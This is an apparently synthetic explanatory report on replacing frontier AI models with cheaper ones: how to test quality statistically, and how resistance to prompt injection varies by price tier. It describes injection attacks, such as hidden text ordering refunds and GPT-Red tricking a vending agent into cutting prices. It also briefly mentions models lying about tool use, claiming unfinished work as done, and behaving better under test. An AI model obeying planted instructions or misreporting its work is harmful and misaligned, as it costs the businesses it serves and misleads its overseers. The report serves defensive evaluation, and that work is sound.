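# Replacing a frontier AI model with a cheaper or faster one: when it is acceptable and when it adds security risk

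## What replacing a model means and why companies do it

Most software that relies on an AI model reaches it over the internet and specifies it in a single line of configuration. Replacing the model means changing that line so that a different model works with the same instructions, tools and data. The model being replaced is often a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available at the time, and usually the most expensive its maker offers. The replacement model is the candidate to take its place, and is cheaper, faster or both.

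A mail-order shop might use a frontier AI model to handle its customer mail. The model reads each message, looks up the order, decides whether the shop's rules allow a refund, pays any refund due and writes a reply. As the bill grows, an engineer tests a model at a tenth of the price on several hundred old messages for which staff have already recorded the right decision. The cheaper model gets as many right as the frontier model, so the shop switches.

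The test was careful, but its old messages all came from ordinary customers. None contained text planted to make the model pay out money the shop did not owe, so the score does not show how either model handles such text. The scoring also took off one mark for any error, whether a model turned down a valid refund or paid the same refund four times. And the engineer did not compare the checks that the providers run around the two models. The shop may have lost nothing on these untested points, and may even have gained, since a low price does not by itself make a model easier to attack, but the test scores cannot show which happened.

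### The mail agent and its attackers

The shop's system is an agent, a model that works in a loop and acts through tools. The surrounding program sends the model a customer's message and a list of the tools it may use. The model responds with a request, such as looking up an order. The program carries out the request and returns the result, and this repeats until the model writes its reply to the customer. A person can decide not to act on a chatbot's bad answer, but when an agent issues a refund by mistake, the money is sent before anyone can step in.

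The shop's instructions and the customer's mail both reach the model as text. A prompt injection exploits this by hiding an instruction in content the model reads, so that the model follows it as if it came from its user. An attacker might write an ordinary complaint about a late parcel and add, in white text on a white background, that the manager has approved a full refund on all the sender's past orders. The attacker needs only the address printed on the shop's invoices, not a password or access to its systems.

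In a jailbreak, a user prompts a model into giving help that its maker trained it to refuse. For example, an employee of the shop might use a story about a novelist doing research to persuade the model to write a convincing fraudulent letter to the shop's customers. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in an injection. A model can be good at resisting one and poor at resisting the other.

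The usual measure for both is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that work. The figure means little unless the reader knows whether it is a share of attempts or of scenarios. Suppose the engineer writes 50 trick messages, each a different scenario, and sends each one ten times because a model can answer the same message differently each time. If 25 of the 500 attempts end in a wrongful refund, the rate per attempt is 5%. If those 25 successes come from 20 different messages, the rate per scenario is 40%, because 20 of the 50 scenarios worked at least once.

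Safeguards are protections outside the model. The shop runs some of them, such as a rule in its payment software that holds any refund above a hundred euros until a person approves it. That rule works the same way whichever model the shop uses. The provider runs others, such as a classifier, a separate program that inspects the model's inputs or outputs and blocks what looks dangerous. The shop may lose the provider's safeguards when it changes models. These safeguards can also fail. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that people may circumvent its classifiers and monitoring, or that staff may disable them by accident.

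Some of the cheapest candidates are open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral publish such models, while Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini are closed and available only as online services. The shop could run an open-weight model on its own machines, so its customers' letters would never leave the building. But it would have to supply any classifier itself.

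### Five kinds of replacement

The simplest replacement is a lower-tier model from the same maker. Makers sell models in a range of price tiers, and OpenAI's range runs from Sol, the most expensive, through Terra to Luna. Woolf (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* that when the GPT-5.6 generation appeared in June 2026, Sol cost $5 per million input tokens and Luna cost $1. (A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one.) The contract, invoice and programming interface stay the same, which makes the change look smaller than it is. Luna is a separate, small model and shouldn't be expected to match Sol.

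A company may instead move from a frontier model to a cheaper one that is newer, sometimes by only a few weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 at $10 per million input tokens and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September at $2. Woolf, who has used both, judges their performance comparable. He also rates Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 above Claude Fable 5.1, which was three weeks older and cost two and a half times as much. These are one experienced programmer's impressions of the quality of the models' work, but the pattern also matters for security. The cheaper model in such a pair is newer, and its maker may have trained it against attacks that were unknown when the older one came out, so price is a poor guide to which is safer.

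Moving to another maker's model changes the most at once: the model and its safety training, the provider's safeguards, often the contract and sometimes the country where the servers are. It is still common. Vercel, a developer platform, runs a gateway, a service that sits between companies' applications and the model makers. Among teams using the gateway that changed models, four in five moved to a newer version and six in ten to a different maker, according to Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines*.

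A maker may also sell the same model at a higher speed. Change Radar's *Vercel / AI Gateway API Changes & Updates* lists a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6, which developers turn on with a speed setting. The buyer is paying for shorter waits, so the bill may not fall. If the maker gets the speed from better hardware, the model's behaviour should hardly change. If it gets the speed by compressing the model or cutting the reasoning effort (how much a model thinks before it answers), the fast version may behave differently under the same name.

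Routing replaces the model for some requests and keeps it for others. A router is a component that decides which model handles each request. The mail agent's router might give "where is my parcel?" to a cheap model and a disputed refund to the frontier model. A single request can also be split between models. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) quotes an Adobe executive as saying that the company's marketing agent has a cheaper model pick out the relevant context, then sends the prompt to a larger one. The Daily Upside's *‘Modelmaxxing’ Replaces ‘Tokenmaxxing’ for Firms Grappling With AI Costs* reports a similar pattern, which the head of strategy at OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, describes as common. A highly capable model plans the task, and cheaper ones carry out the routine steps. The technology is still young. The co-founder of Tetrate, which sells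 automatic routing, conceded to Marshall that the company is not yet "fully there" in knowing which model suits which task. Routing also means that testing one model no longer tests the system, because the router may send the next message to a different model.

### Why companies do it

The obvious reason to replace a model is to save money. Soni reported for Reuters in June 2026 that AI bills could rise even as prices per token fell, because AI firms were moving customers from flat subscriptions to usage-based charges and tasks had come to involve more steps, more data and longer inputs. If the price of a token halves but an agent uses three times as many, the task costs 50% more. Uber reportedly spent its entire 2026 AI budget in four months.

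According to a note by the bank Citi, cited in the same report, Chinese models cost as little as 18 cents per million tokens, against an average of $4 for the top models, and the share of OpenRouter's tokens that went to open models rose from 34% in January to 65% in June. The 22-fold price gap compares the cheapest Chinese price with an average, so it overstates the saving. An analyst at Counterpoint Research described a smaller gap to The Daily Upside, with models such as DeepSeek and Qwen typically costing under $5 per million output tokens and American frontier models costing $25 to $30.

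Large companies were using Chinese models by the summer. The research firm IDC surveyed 260 American decision-makers at companies with more than 1,000 employees. According to The Daily Upside, 47% reported using Chinese models for at least one purpose, and 20% reported extensive use. One purpose could be a small trial, so the 20% figure is a better guide to how many firms rely on these models. IDC declined to conclude from its data that cost was the main reason for choosing among models.

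Then, over the summer and autumn, the American makers cut their own prices. The table shows list prices in dollars per million tokens. The last row is from Marshall, and the rest are from Woolf.

| Model | Date of price (2026) | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June | 5.00 | 30.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 26 June | 1.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, after cut | 30 July | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 10.00 | 50.00 |
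| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 10.00 | 50.00 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 22 September | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 4.00 | 20.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 8.00 | 40.00 |

When frontier models get cheaper, replacing them can save fewer dollars but a larger percentage. At OpenAI, the price gap between Sol and Luna shrank from $24 per million output tokens in June to $9.50 in September. A shop with a modest volume of mail therefore saves less by moving down a tier than it would have in June. But the percentage saved rose from 80% to 95%, because Sol went from costing five times as much as Luna to twenty times as much.

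List prices are an incomplete guide to what an agent costs to run. An agent re-reads the whole conversation at every step, and model makers charge a lower rate for text cached from the step before. Woolf puts these cached reads at 96% to 99% of what a coding agent spends on tokens. When Anthropic launched Fable 5.1, it kept Fable 5's input and output prices but cut the cache price by three quarters, which he estimates made the model 70% to 75% cheaper for coding agents. Indexes of token prices are also an unreliable guide to price levels, though the two here both show prices falling. ITPro's *AI’s price tag is starting to shape its path through the enterprise* reports that one index fell from more than $2 per million tokens in June to $0.95 on 25 October. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT, Codex Usage Limits As Fundraising Plans Reportedly Shrink* reports that another, from the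 expense-management firm Ramp, stood at about $0.59 on 20 October, down 35% since the end of June.

Companies still kept moving work to cheaper models. The business software company SAP said in October that it had replaced some of the most expensive models in its products, including an internal consulting assistant, with cheaper ones where performance remained strong. It expects more than €2 billion in efficiency gains over two years, according to CNA's *SAP swaps costly AI models for cheaper alternatives*. SAP charges customers per completed task, so it keeps whatever it saves on the model. In November, the consultancy Capgemini published a survey of 500 executives at companies with revenue above $1 billion. Nearly six in ten planned to use more open-weight models over the next year, and half said they would keep closed models for tasks difficult enough to justify the cost, according to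 CNA's *Most large firms plan higher open-weight AI use to cap bills*.

Traffic figures show the same trend. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reports that open-weight models handled 11% of tokens on its gateway in April and 29% in June. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) puts their August share at 56% of tokens but only 14% of spending. On OpenRouter, Capgemini found that they accounted for 72% of traffic and 27% of spending in September. These numbers probably overstate how far companies in general have moved, because, as Clubic points out, Vercel's customers are not the whole market and the main attraction of a gateway is easy switching. Token share also doesn't show whether the models were used for tasks like sorting product reviews or for decisions like granting refunds.

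Companies make these moves for much the same reason. A Google Cloud vice-president told Business Standard, in *Enterprises face a reckoning in their AI costs*, that the best model is "the smallest model that drives the outcome you need", and SAP's finance chief describes choosing the cheapest model that does a task to the required standard. This rule is sensible, but how well it works depends on what the company includes in the standard. The mail-order shop's standard required correct decisions on old messages but did not cover planted instructions.

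There is only partial data on how often replacements go wrong. In October, VentureBeat, a technology news site, surveyed people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Marshall reports that 47% said their company had replaced the model in a live system within the past year while keeping the application around it. Of those, 55% said the new model did as well as the old one or better. The other 45% said either that performance dropped and they had to rework the application, or that they went back to the original model. VentureBeat asked about performance, but not about security or whether the new model was cheaper. Leaving out security matters because customers complain when an agent starts giving worse answers, but an agent that has become easier to trick gives the same good answers as before until someone sends it a message that exploits the weakness.

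## Testing whether the cheaper model does the work well enough

Many developers change models with very little testing. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub, where programmers publish code, for changes that moved an application off a model that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google was retiring. Of the 5,139 changes found, 8% altered the prompts and 4.5% mentioned an evaluation or a regression suite, a set of tests that check whether things that used to work still do. These figures are rough, because only 62% of a hand-checked sample were real migrations and developers don't always mention testing in the note they attach to a change. Still, most developers seem to have just replaced one model's name with another's.

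The mail-order shop's engineer did better by testing the cheaper model on old messages. But even for ordinary mail, two models can get equal scores without doing the work equally well.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose the engineer had tested only 100 messages. The frontier model handles 94 correctly and the replacement handles 92. Both succeed on 89 messages, only the frontier model succeeds on five, and only the replacement succeeds on three. By a standard significance test, two equally good models would show a gap at least this large by luck about 73% of the time. The engineer therefore reports no significant difference, and the shop takes this to mean the models are equally good.

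But the results on those 100 messages are also consistent with a replacement that fails on nearly seven more messages in every hundred. The test was too small to detect that difference. If the standard is "no significant difference", a cheaper model is more likely to be approved when it is tested on fewer tasks.

In a non-inferiority test, the company assumes that the replacement is unacceptably worse unless the data rule this out. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes the method for cases where a candidate model has an advantage, such as lower cost, that its performance score doesn't include. The company first sets a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss of quality it will accept. After the test, it calculates an upper bound on the loss, using a method that gives too low a bound in only one test in twenty. If the bound is below the margin, the replacement passes.

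### A worked example

The shop starts by drawing messages at random from the past few months. It should use its own messages because neither a model's price nor its success on other work reliably predicts how well it will do on the shop's. On *KlinikeBench* (2026), a benchmark of clinical tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 24.3% of tasks at $1.09 each. Claude Opus 5.5 cost about four fifths less, at about $0.20 per task, and succeeded on 28.8%. GPT-5.6 Luna cost 98% less than Astra, at $0.02 per task, but succeeded on only 7.5%.

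A model that beats another on public benchmarks can still do worse on business tasks. Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* compares GPT-5.5 with two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheaper Terra. Sol had beaten GPT-5.5 on seven of eight public agent benchmarks, and Terra had beaten it on six of seven. Toloka then ran all three on 711 business workflows of its own, such as travel cancellations and payroll corrections. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 succeeded 65.7% of the time, Sol 62.0% and Terra 57.0%. Toloka sells evaluations, so it gains if companies distrust public benchmarks. It also tested GPT-5.5 about two months before the others and can't rule out an unannounced change in OpenAI's service. But it ran all three models on the same tasks, which someone comparing published scores usually can't do.

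Next the shop sets its margin, which statistics can't determine. A margin of 3 points means accepting up to 30 more mishandled messages per thousand in return for a smaller bill, so the people who will have to clean up those mistakes should help to set it. The shop must also set it before the test, because afterwards it can always find a margin that the result meets. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) tested compressed coding models on 542 tasks with a margin of 3 points, which it acknowledges was chosen after seeing the data. For two of the model sizes, one method gave a p-value of 0.051, just missing the usual cut-off of 0.05, and another gave 0.041, just meeting it. A small change to the margin would have made the two methods agree, with both sizes passing if it were wider and failing if it were narrower.

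The shop settles on 3 points and runs both models on the same 1,000 messages.

| | Replacement succeeds | Replacement fails |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model succeeds | 890 | 50 |
| Frontier model fails | 30 | 30 |

The frontier model succeeds on 940 messages and the replacement on 920, a loss of 2.0 points. On 920 messages the two models did equally well or equally badly, so the loss comes entirely from the 80 on which they disagree. The standard error, a measure of how far luck typically moves the result, is

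√(50 + 30 − (50 − 30)² ÷ 1,000) ÷ 1,000 = √79.6 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.0089,

or about 0.89 points. The one-sided 95% upper bound is 1.645 standard errors above the observed loss, so it comes to 2.0 + 1.645 × 0.89, or about 3.5 points.

That is more than 3 points, so the replacement has not met the margin. The shop hasn't shown that the model is too weak either, since the true loss may well be 2 points or less. It has too little data to tell. With 4,000 messages in the same proportions, the models would disagree on 320, the standard error would halve and the bound would fall to about 2.7 points. The replacement would then pass, even though an ordinary significance test on those messages would show, with very little room for doubt, that it is worse than the frontier model. Both results can hold because the shop had already decided that it could accept a loss of that size.

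Using the same messages for both models makes the test more precise. If the shop had given each model a different set of 1,000 messages, the bound would have been about 3.9 points, because one set might have been harder than the other. The shop should also choose the number of messages in advance. If it keeps adding small batches and stops as soon as the bound falls below 3 points, a bad model is more likely to pass by chance.

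In Toloka's results, Terra's loss against GPT-5.5 was 8.7 points, with a 95% interval from 6.7 to 10.7, so Terra clearly fails the shop's 3-point margin. Sol's loss was 3.7 points, with an interval from 1.8 to 5.7. Sol was almost certainly worse than GPT-5.5, but 711 workflows were too few to show whether it was more than 3 points worse.

Some companies set a stricter standard. Verint, which makes customer-service software, had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts et al., 2026) reports that the company kept only candidates it could confidently call more accurate than the old model. It dropped Google's Gemma 3 27B, whose accuracy on Verint's internal questions was somewhere between 4.8 points worse and 6.0 points better than the old model's. Gemma would have passed if Verint had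 allowed a 5-point margin. Verint could be this strict because its old model was weak by current standards and most of the candidates beat it. For most of the work it chose Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model in a lower price tier than the old one, which answered faster and scored about 10 points higher on the internal questions. A company replacing one of today's frontier models is less likely to find a cheaper one that is clearly better, so it will usually need to allow a margin.

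### Running each task more than once

A model's answers vary from run to run, so the result of a single run depends partly on luck. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 900 benchmark questions 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably changed between two models only if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change passed a statistical test that corrects for checking hundreds of questions at once. Across the three possible upgrades, they found 457 reliable changes, 202 of them for the worse.

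Xu and Wu then imitated an ordinary test by picking one answer per question from each model. In 175 cases the older model's answer was right and the newer one's was wrong, but only 87 of these were reliable regressions. The test also missed 115 of the 202 reliable regressions. An engineer who looks for lost abilities by reading the new model's wrong answers may therefore spend up to half the time on noise and still miss most of the reliable regressions.

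Repeated runs do not replace extra tasks, though. *Stateful CARS* (2026) tested a guard that makes an agent reject certain actions, using 15 tasks in each of six experiments. The analysis correctly counts the 90 paired runs as 15 independent units, because rerunning a task gives little information about other tasks. Four of the six experiments missed a 10-point margin only because their intervals were wider than the margin, and two experiments with the same model configuration gave opposite results, one 13 points worse and one 13 points better. Toloka handled repeated runs by averaging each workflow's five runs into a single score before comparing models. The shop has the same problem if 40 of its messages concern one late delivery lorry, because those messages are closer to one task than to 40.

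To estimate the average loss, the shop should usually spend its budget on testing more messages rather than rerunning the same ones. Repeated runs are most useful for messages where a mistake would be expensive, because the shop needs to know whether a model fails on them once in fifty tries or every other time.

### What an average hides

A model's average score can rise even as it gets worse at many tasks. In Xu and Wu's tests of following instructions, GPT-5.5 scored 1.9 points higher on average than GPT-5.4, but it did reliably worse on 8.3% of the questions and reliably better on another 11.3%. These shares are probably higher than a company would see on its own work, because Xu and Wu chose benchmarks that were neither trivial nor hopeless for the models. They also studied upgrades between flagship models rather than moves to a cheaper tier.

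*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) used six benchmarks to test whether signals such as the new model's confidence in its answer could predict which tasks would suffer. Confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparing the old and new models' output probabilities worked best for harder mathematics and code. No signal worked everywhere, so a company has to run the tasks to find out which ones suffer.

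The shop then needs to know which tasks got worse. Of the 50 messages that only the frontier model handled correctly, the replacement might have written clumsy replies to 47 and issued duplicate refunds for the other three. The shop should sort errors by consequence rather than count them all alike, as the engineer did, and set a limit for each kind, perhaps a 3-point margin for clumsy replies and a much lower ceiling for wrongful payments. Verint similarly counted "I don't know" separately from wrong answers, because a support agent can recover from it more easily than from a confident mistake.

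The average also depends on the mix of tasks. Sol scored higher than GPT-5.5 on Toloka's manufacturing workflows but lower overall, by 3.7 points when Toloka weighted six business areas equally and by 4.4 points when it weighted every task equally. A company should weight its results by how often each kind of task appears in its real traffic.

Showing that serious errors are rare takes many trials. Suppose the replacement model makes no wrongful payments in 300 test messages. If its true error rate were 1%, it would still have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of getting this result, so the test rules out only rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence. A shop that receives 2,000 messages a day could pass this test and still make 20 wrongful payments a day. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper bound on the error rate after a test with no failures is three divided by the number of trials. Showing that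 the rate is below one in a thousand would therefore take about 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below one in ten thousand would take about 30,000.

The shop can learn more from its 300 trials by running them on the riskiest messages, which are refund requests. If 300 refund requests produce no wrongful payment, the shop can put the rate of wrongful payments at no more than about 1% of refund requests. If one message in twenty asks for a refund, that is at most about 0.05% of all mail, provided that the model never pays a refund nobody asked for. This arithmetic doesn't cover attacks, because an attacker picks the message most likely to work. Resistance to attack therefore needs separate tests.

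### Checking the grader

Staff can't mark 4,000 messages for two models, let alone several runs of each, so companies often use another AI model instead. Casey and colleagues compared five automatic graders with the joint judgement of three people, who marked a sample of answers without seeing the graders' verdicts. On Verint's internal questions, a correctness score from RAGAS, a widely used evaluation toolkit, accepted 76% of the right answers but also 69% of the wrong ones. The best grader, which Verint built to check answers against the full source documents, accepted 91% of the right answers and 38% of the wrong ones. Because people marked only a small sample, the 38% could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 58%.

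Errors like these add noise, and they also make models look more alike than they are, which favours the cheaper model whenever it is worse. Suppose a grader accepts a share T of right answers and a share F of wrong ones, whichever model wrote them. A model that is right a share p of the time then scores T × p + F × (1 − p), so the true difference between two models is multiplied by T − F. For Verint's best grader that factor is about 0.53, so a replacement could meet a 3-point margin when its true loss was nearly 6 points. With the RAGAS score the factor is 0.07, and a true loss of 10 points would show up as less than one.

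To correct for this, a company can have people mark a sample, estimate T and F, and divide the measured loss by T − F. The interval must then widen, because T and F are uncertain too. Verint does all this in one statistical model, which uses the same error rates for every candidate. That assumption could fail if the grader prefers one model's style of writing, so it helps to have people mark some answers from both models. A good place to start is the messages on which the two models disagree, of which there were only 80 in the worked example.

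How strict the grader should be depends on who or what uses the output. In Xu and Wu's tests, Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 on following instructions under strict scoring, but 0.04 points lower when the scoring allowed small differences in format. A person would hardly notice those differences, but a program that expects an exact format could break. Verint, whose software needed answers in XML, a structured text format, rejected two of OpenAI's open-weight models because they couldn't produce it consistently.

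With agents, the grader should check what the agent did as well as what it wrote. Toloka compared the final state of each workflow's database with the state an expert had specified. In one failed run, the model correctly calculated that a customer was owed $662 but refunded $697. A grader that read only the model's reasoning would probably have accepted the run. Toloka's exact checks also wrongly failed some tasks because a timestamp lacked a time zone or notifications were in a different order, but removing those tasks changed no result by more than 0.2 points.

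The shop should also use the same version of the grader for both models. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that judge how relevant documents are to a search. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash with version 3.5 made the judgement worse on 4.8% of query and document pairs with one prompt and on 11.5% with another. If the shop compares last year's marks for the frontier model with new marks for the replacement, part of the difference may come from a change in the grader.

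### Retuning the prompts first

A prompt adjusted over two years to suit one model may not suit another. Qwen3-32B, the model Verint eventually chose, at first had trouble with the required XML, but adding a few examples to the prompt quickly fixed this. If Verint had tested the model only with the old prompt, it might have rejected its best option over a formatting problem.

*Prompt Migration* (2025) describes the procedure the software company Tursio uses to move to a new model. The company runs a set of test tasks on the new model, rewrites the prompts for those that fail with help from the model maker's prompting guide, and repeats this until all the tasks pass. It then runs a separate set of regression tests to check that existing work is stable, and if any fail, it starts again. Tursio's first migration took a couple of months, and the company says this procedure cut the time to a couple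 of weeks.

Retuning the prompt doesn't always help. Casey and colleagues tried three approaches on Amazon's Nova 2 Lite: following Amazon's advice by hand, using Amazon's prompt optimiser, and using a research tool that searches for better prompts automatically. None produced a prompt that was clearly better than the old one on both the internal questions and HotpotQA, a public question set. One of the automatically found prompts improved accuracy on the internal questions by 8 points, partly because the model answered "I don't know" more often, but it didn't improve accuracy on HotpotQA.

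A prompt can therefore look like an improvement on one set of tasks and fail on another. The shop should tune the prompt on one batch of messages and not look at the 1,000 or 4,000 messages for the final test until it has finished changing the prompt.

The company needs to set the reasoning effort at the same time. Higher settings cost more, and the benefit varies by model. On Toloka's workflows, the two GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Sol, each used about 1,100 more reasoning tokens per run at "xhigh" than at medium. The extra effort raised Terra's success rate by 2.5 points and left Sol's almost unchanged. If the cheaper model passes only with the extra effort, the company has to keep running it at that setting and include the added tokens in its cost.

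### Replaying past conversations

The shop's tests so far have required messages with known right answers. OpenAI's deployment simulation needs only records of past conversations, and the shop could adapt it. OpenAI uses it to estimate, before releasing a model, how often the model will misbehave in ordinary use.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI forecasts a new model's misbehaviour. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying information and cuts each one off after a user message. The new model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, then graders count how often each known kind, such as lying about tool use, occurs. After release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real traffic to check how accurate the forecast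 was.

Real conversations do not look like tests, which is an advantage because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it labelled 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of replayed traffic as tests, compared with at least 98.9% for conventional test suites.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate of some misbehaviour is 10 per 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, such as claiming to have finished work that the model had not done. These two figures measure how realistic the replay is, not how well it predicts a new model's behaviour,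 because OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5 and compared the results with what it had originally done.

When the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by at least half, Williams and colleagues' method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But across all the categories the researchers tracked for GPT-5.4, the method was no more accurate than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real service.

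Replay can also miss rare failures. OpenAI says that in its experiments the method could not measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and a failure that happens once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a million replays. The system card's ChatGPT replays cover only Sol, so a company moving to the cheaper Terra or Luna has no equivalent forecast from OpenAI and would have to run its own replays.

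The company's own recent logs are the best material for this test. Williams and colleagues' forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 when they used WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, and by 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT traffic.

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat because the agent needs its tools to respond. If the shop connects the replacement to the real payment system, the replay will send real refunds. OpenAI instead has another model imitate the tools. For coding agents, it gives that model the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services. To test how realistic the simulation is, OpenAI shows a judge model a real run and a simulated one and asks it to pick the real one. The judge chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the imitating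 model had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In the later test with Sol, the judge chose wrongly 42% of the time.

The shop's agent has only a few tools, so its replay can be simpler. The order lookup can read from a copy of the database as it stood when the message arrived, and a stand-in for the payment tool can record each refund and return a confirmation without moving any money. Each replay should begin with the customer's first message, so that the replacement makes every decision itself instead of continuing from steps the frontier model got right. But the customer's later messages were replies to the frontier model. Once the replacement writes something different, the shop can't tell from the log what the customer would have said next, and can find out only in a limited live trial.

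## Resistance to prompt injection across price tiers

The tests described so far used ordinary mail, so they don't show whether a cheaper model is more likely to obey an instruction that a fraudster has hidden in a complaint to the mail-order shop. Published results on this are mixed. In results that Anthropic published in July 2026, attackers succeeded more than twice as often against Luna, the cheapest GPT-5.6 model, as against Sol, the most expensive. In OpenAI's own tests, the two models performed nearly equally, and Luna did better in one test. Among Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 5 resisted attacks on coding agents far better than Claude Opus 4.8, which is in a higher price tier.

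Some of this disagreement may be real, but some exists because the tests differ in where the attacks come from and how many tries the attacker gets. Either difference can change which model looks safer.

### Where the attacks come from

To measure resistance, a tester gives an agent a harmless task, plants an instruction in something the agent will read and checks whether the agent follows it. The easiest tests to set up use a fixed set of known attacks, which also makes scores easy to compare across models. But model makers can train against known attacks, and real attackers can invent new ones. In the *System Card* (2026) released with Claude Opus 5, Anthropic warns that fixed sets can give "a false sense of security". The company has stopped using a benchmark called Agent Red Teaming because Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, so the results barely distinguished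 one model from the next.

A tester can also take attacks developed against one group of models and try them on another. This simulates a fraudster who doesn't know which model the shop uses. The results depend heavily on which models the attackers practised on, since an attack refined until it works on one model will usually work better on that model than on others. Anthropic says its figure for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is not directly comparable with the rest because Gemini was one of the models used to collect the attacks.

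An engineer can easily bias a comparison of two models by testing them on messages chosen because they fooled one of them. If the engineer collects messages that have fooled the frontier model and tries them on the replacement, the replacement has an unfair advantage, because the frontier model is already known to fail on every message in the set. If the engineer instead writes new messages until some of them fool the replacement, the frontier model has the advantage.

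The most demanding tests use an adaptive attacker, a person or program that sees how the agent responds, changes the attack and tries again. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to do this and then used to attack an AI agent running a vending machine in the company's office. GPT-Red had a description of the system and refined its attacks on a simulated copy. The same attacks worked on the real agent, which cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordered a new item worth more than $100 and offered it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order.

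Adaptive tests can be harder to withstand than real attacks. In Anthropic's tests, the attacker practises on the test scenarios themselves and gets many tries at each. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually can't see the system they are attacking and are more likely to be noticed if they try repeatedly. The mail-order shop is more exposed than that suggests, though, because a fraudster can write to it from a dozen addresses and learn what works from the replies and from whether any money arrives.

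### The Gray Swan benchmark

The clearest published comparison of price tiers uses transferred attacks. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models, ran a public competition in which people tried to take over AI agents through the material the agents read (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). It then worked with Anthropic, other model makers and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies to build a benchmark with 28 new scenarios.

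In these scenarios an agent writes code, operates a computer through its screen or calls other tools. The attacks try to make it do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data, deleting files, compromising a system or sending money. A wrongful refund from the mail-order shop would count as sending money. The testers removed duplicates from the attacks that participants found and kept 1,130 that worked well across several models, about 40 per scenario.

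Anthropic ran the benchmark with extended thinking switched on for every model. The table shows how likely an attacker was to succeed at least once in 15 attempts.

| Model | Maker | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
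| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

Within GPT-5.6, the cheaper models are less resistant to prompt injection. At launch, Terra cost half as much as Sol, and Luna a fifth as much, according to OpenAI's announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog. An attacker with 15 attempts was about one and a half times as likely to succeed against Terra as against Sol, and 2.2 times as likely against Luna. If all 28 scenarios count equally, an attacker who made 15 attempts at each would expect to succeed in five or six against Sol, eight or nine against Terra and twelve against Luna.

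GPT-5.5, the previous flagship, resisted prompt injection about as well as Sol and clearly better than Terra, so being newer did not make up for Terra's lower tier here. The models ranked in the same order for quality of work on Toloka's business workflows, so a company that moved from GPT-5.5 to Terra could get both weaker resistance and worse work.

Resistance to prompt injection differs more between makers than between price tiers. An attacker was about three times as likely to succeed against Sonnet 5 as against Opus 5, but more than three times as likely to succeed against Sol as against Sonnet 5. On these figures, a company that moved from Sol, OpenAI's most expensive GPT-5.6 model, to Sonnet 5, Anthropic's middle tier, would gain resistance.

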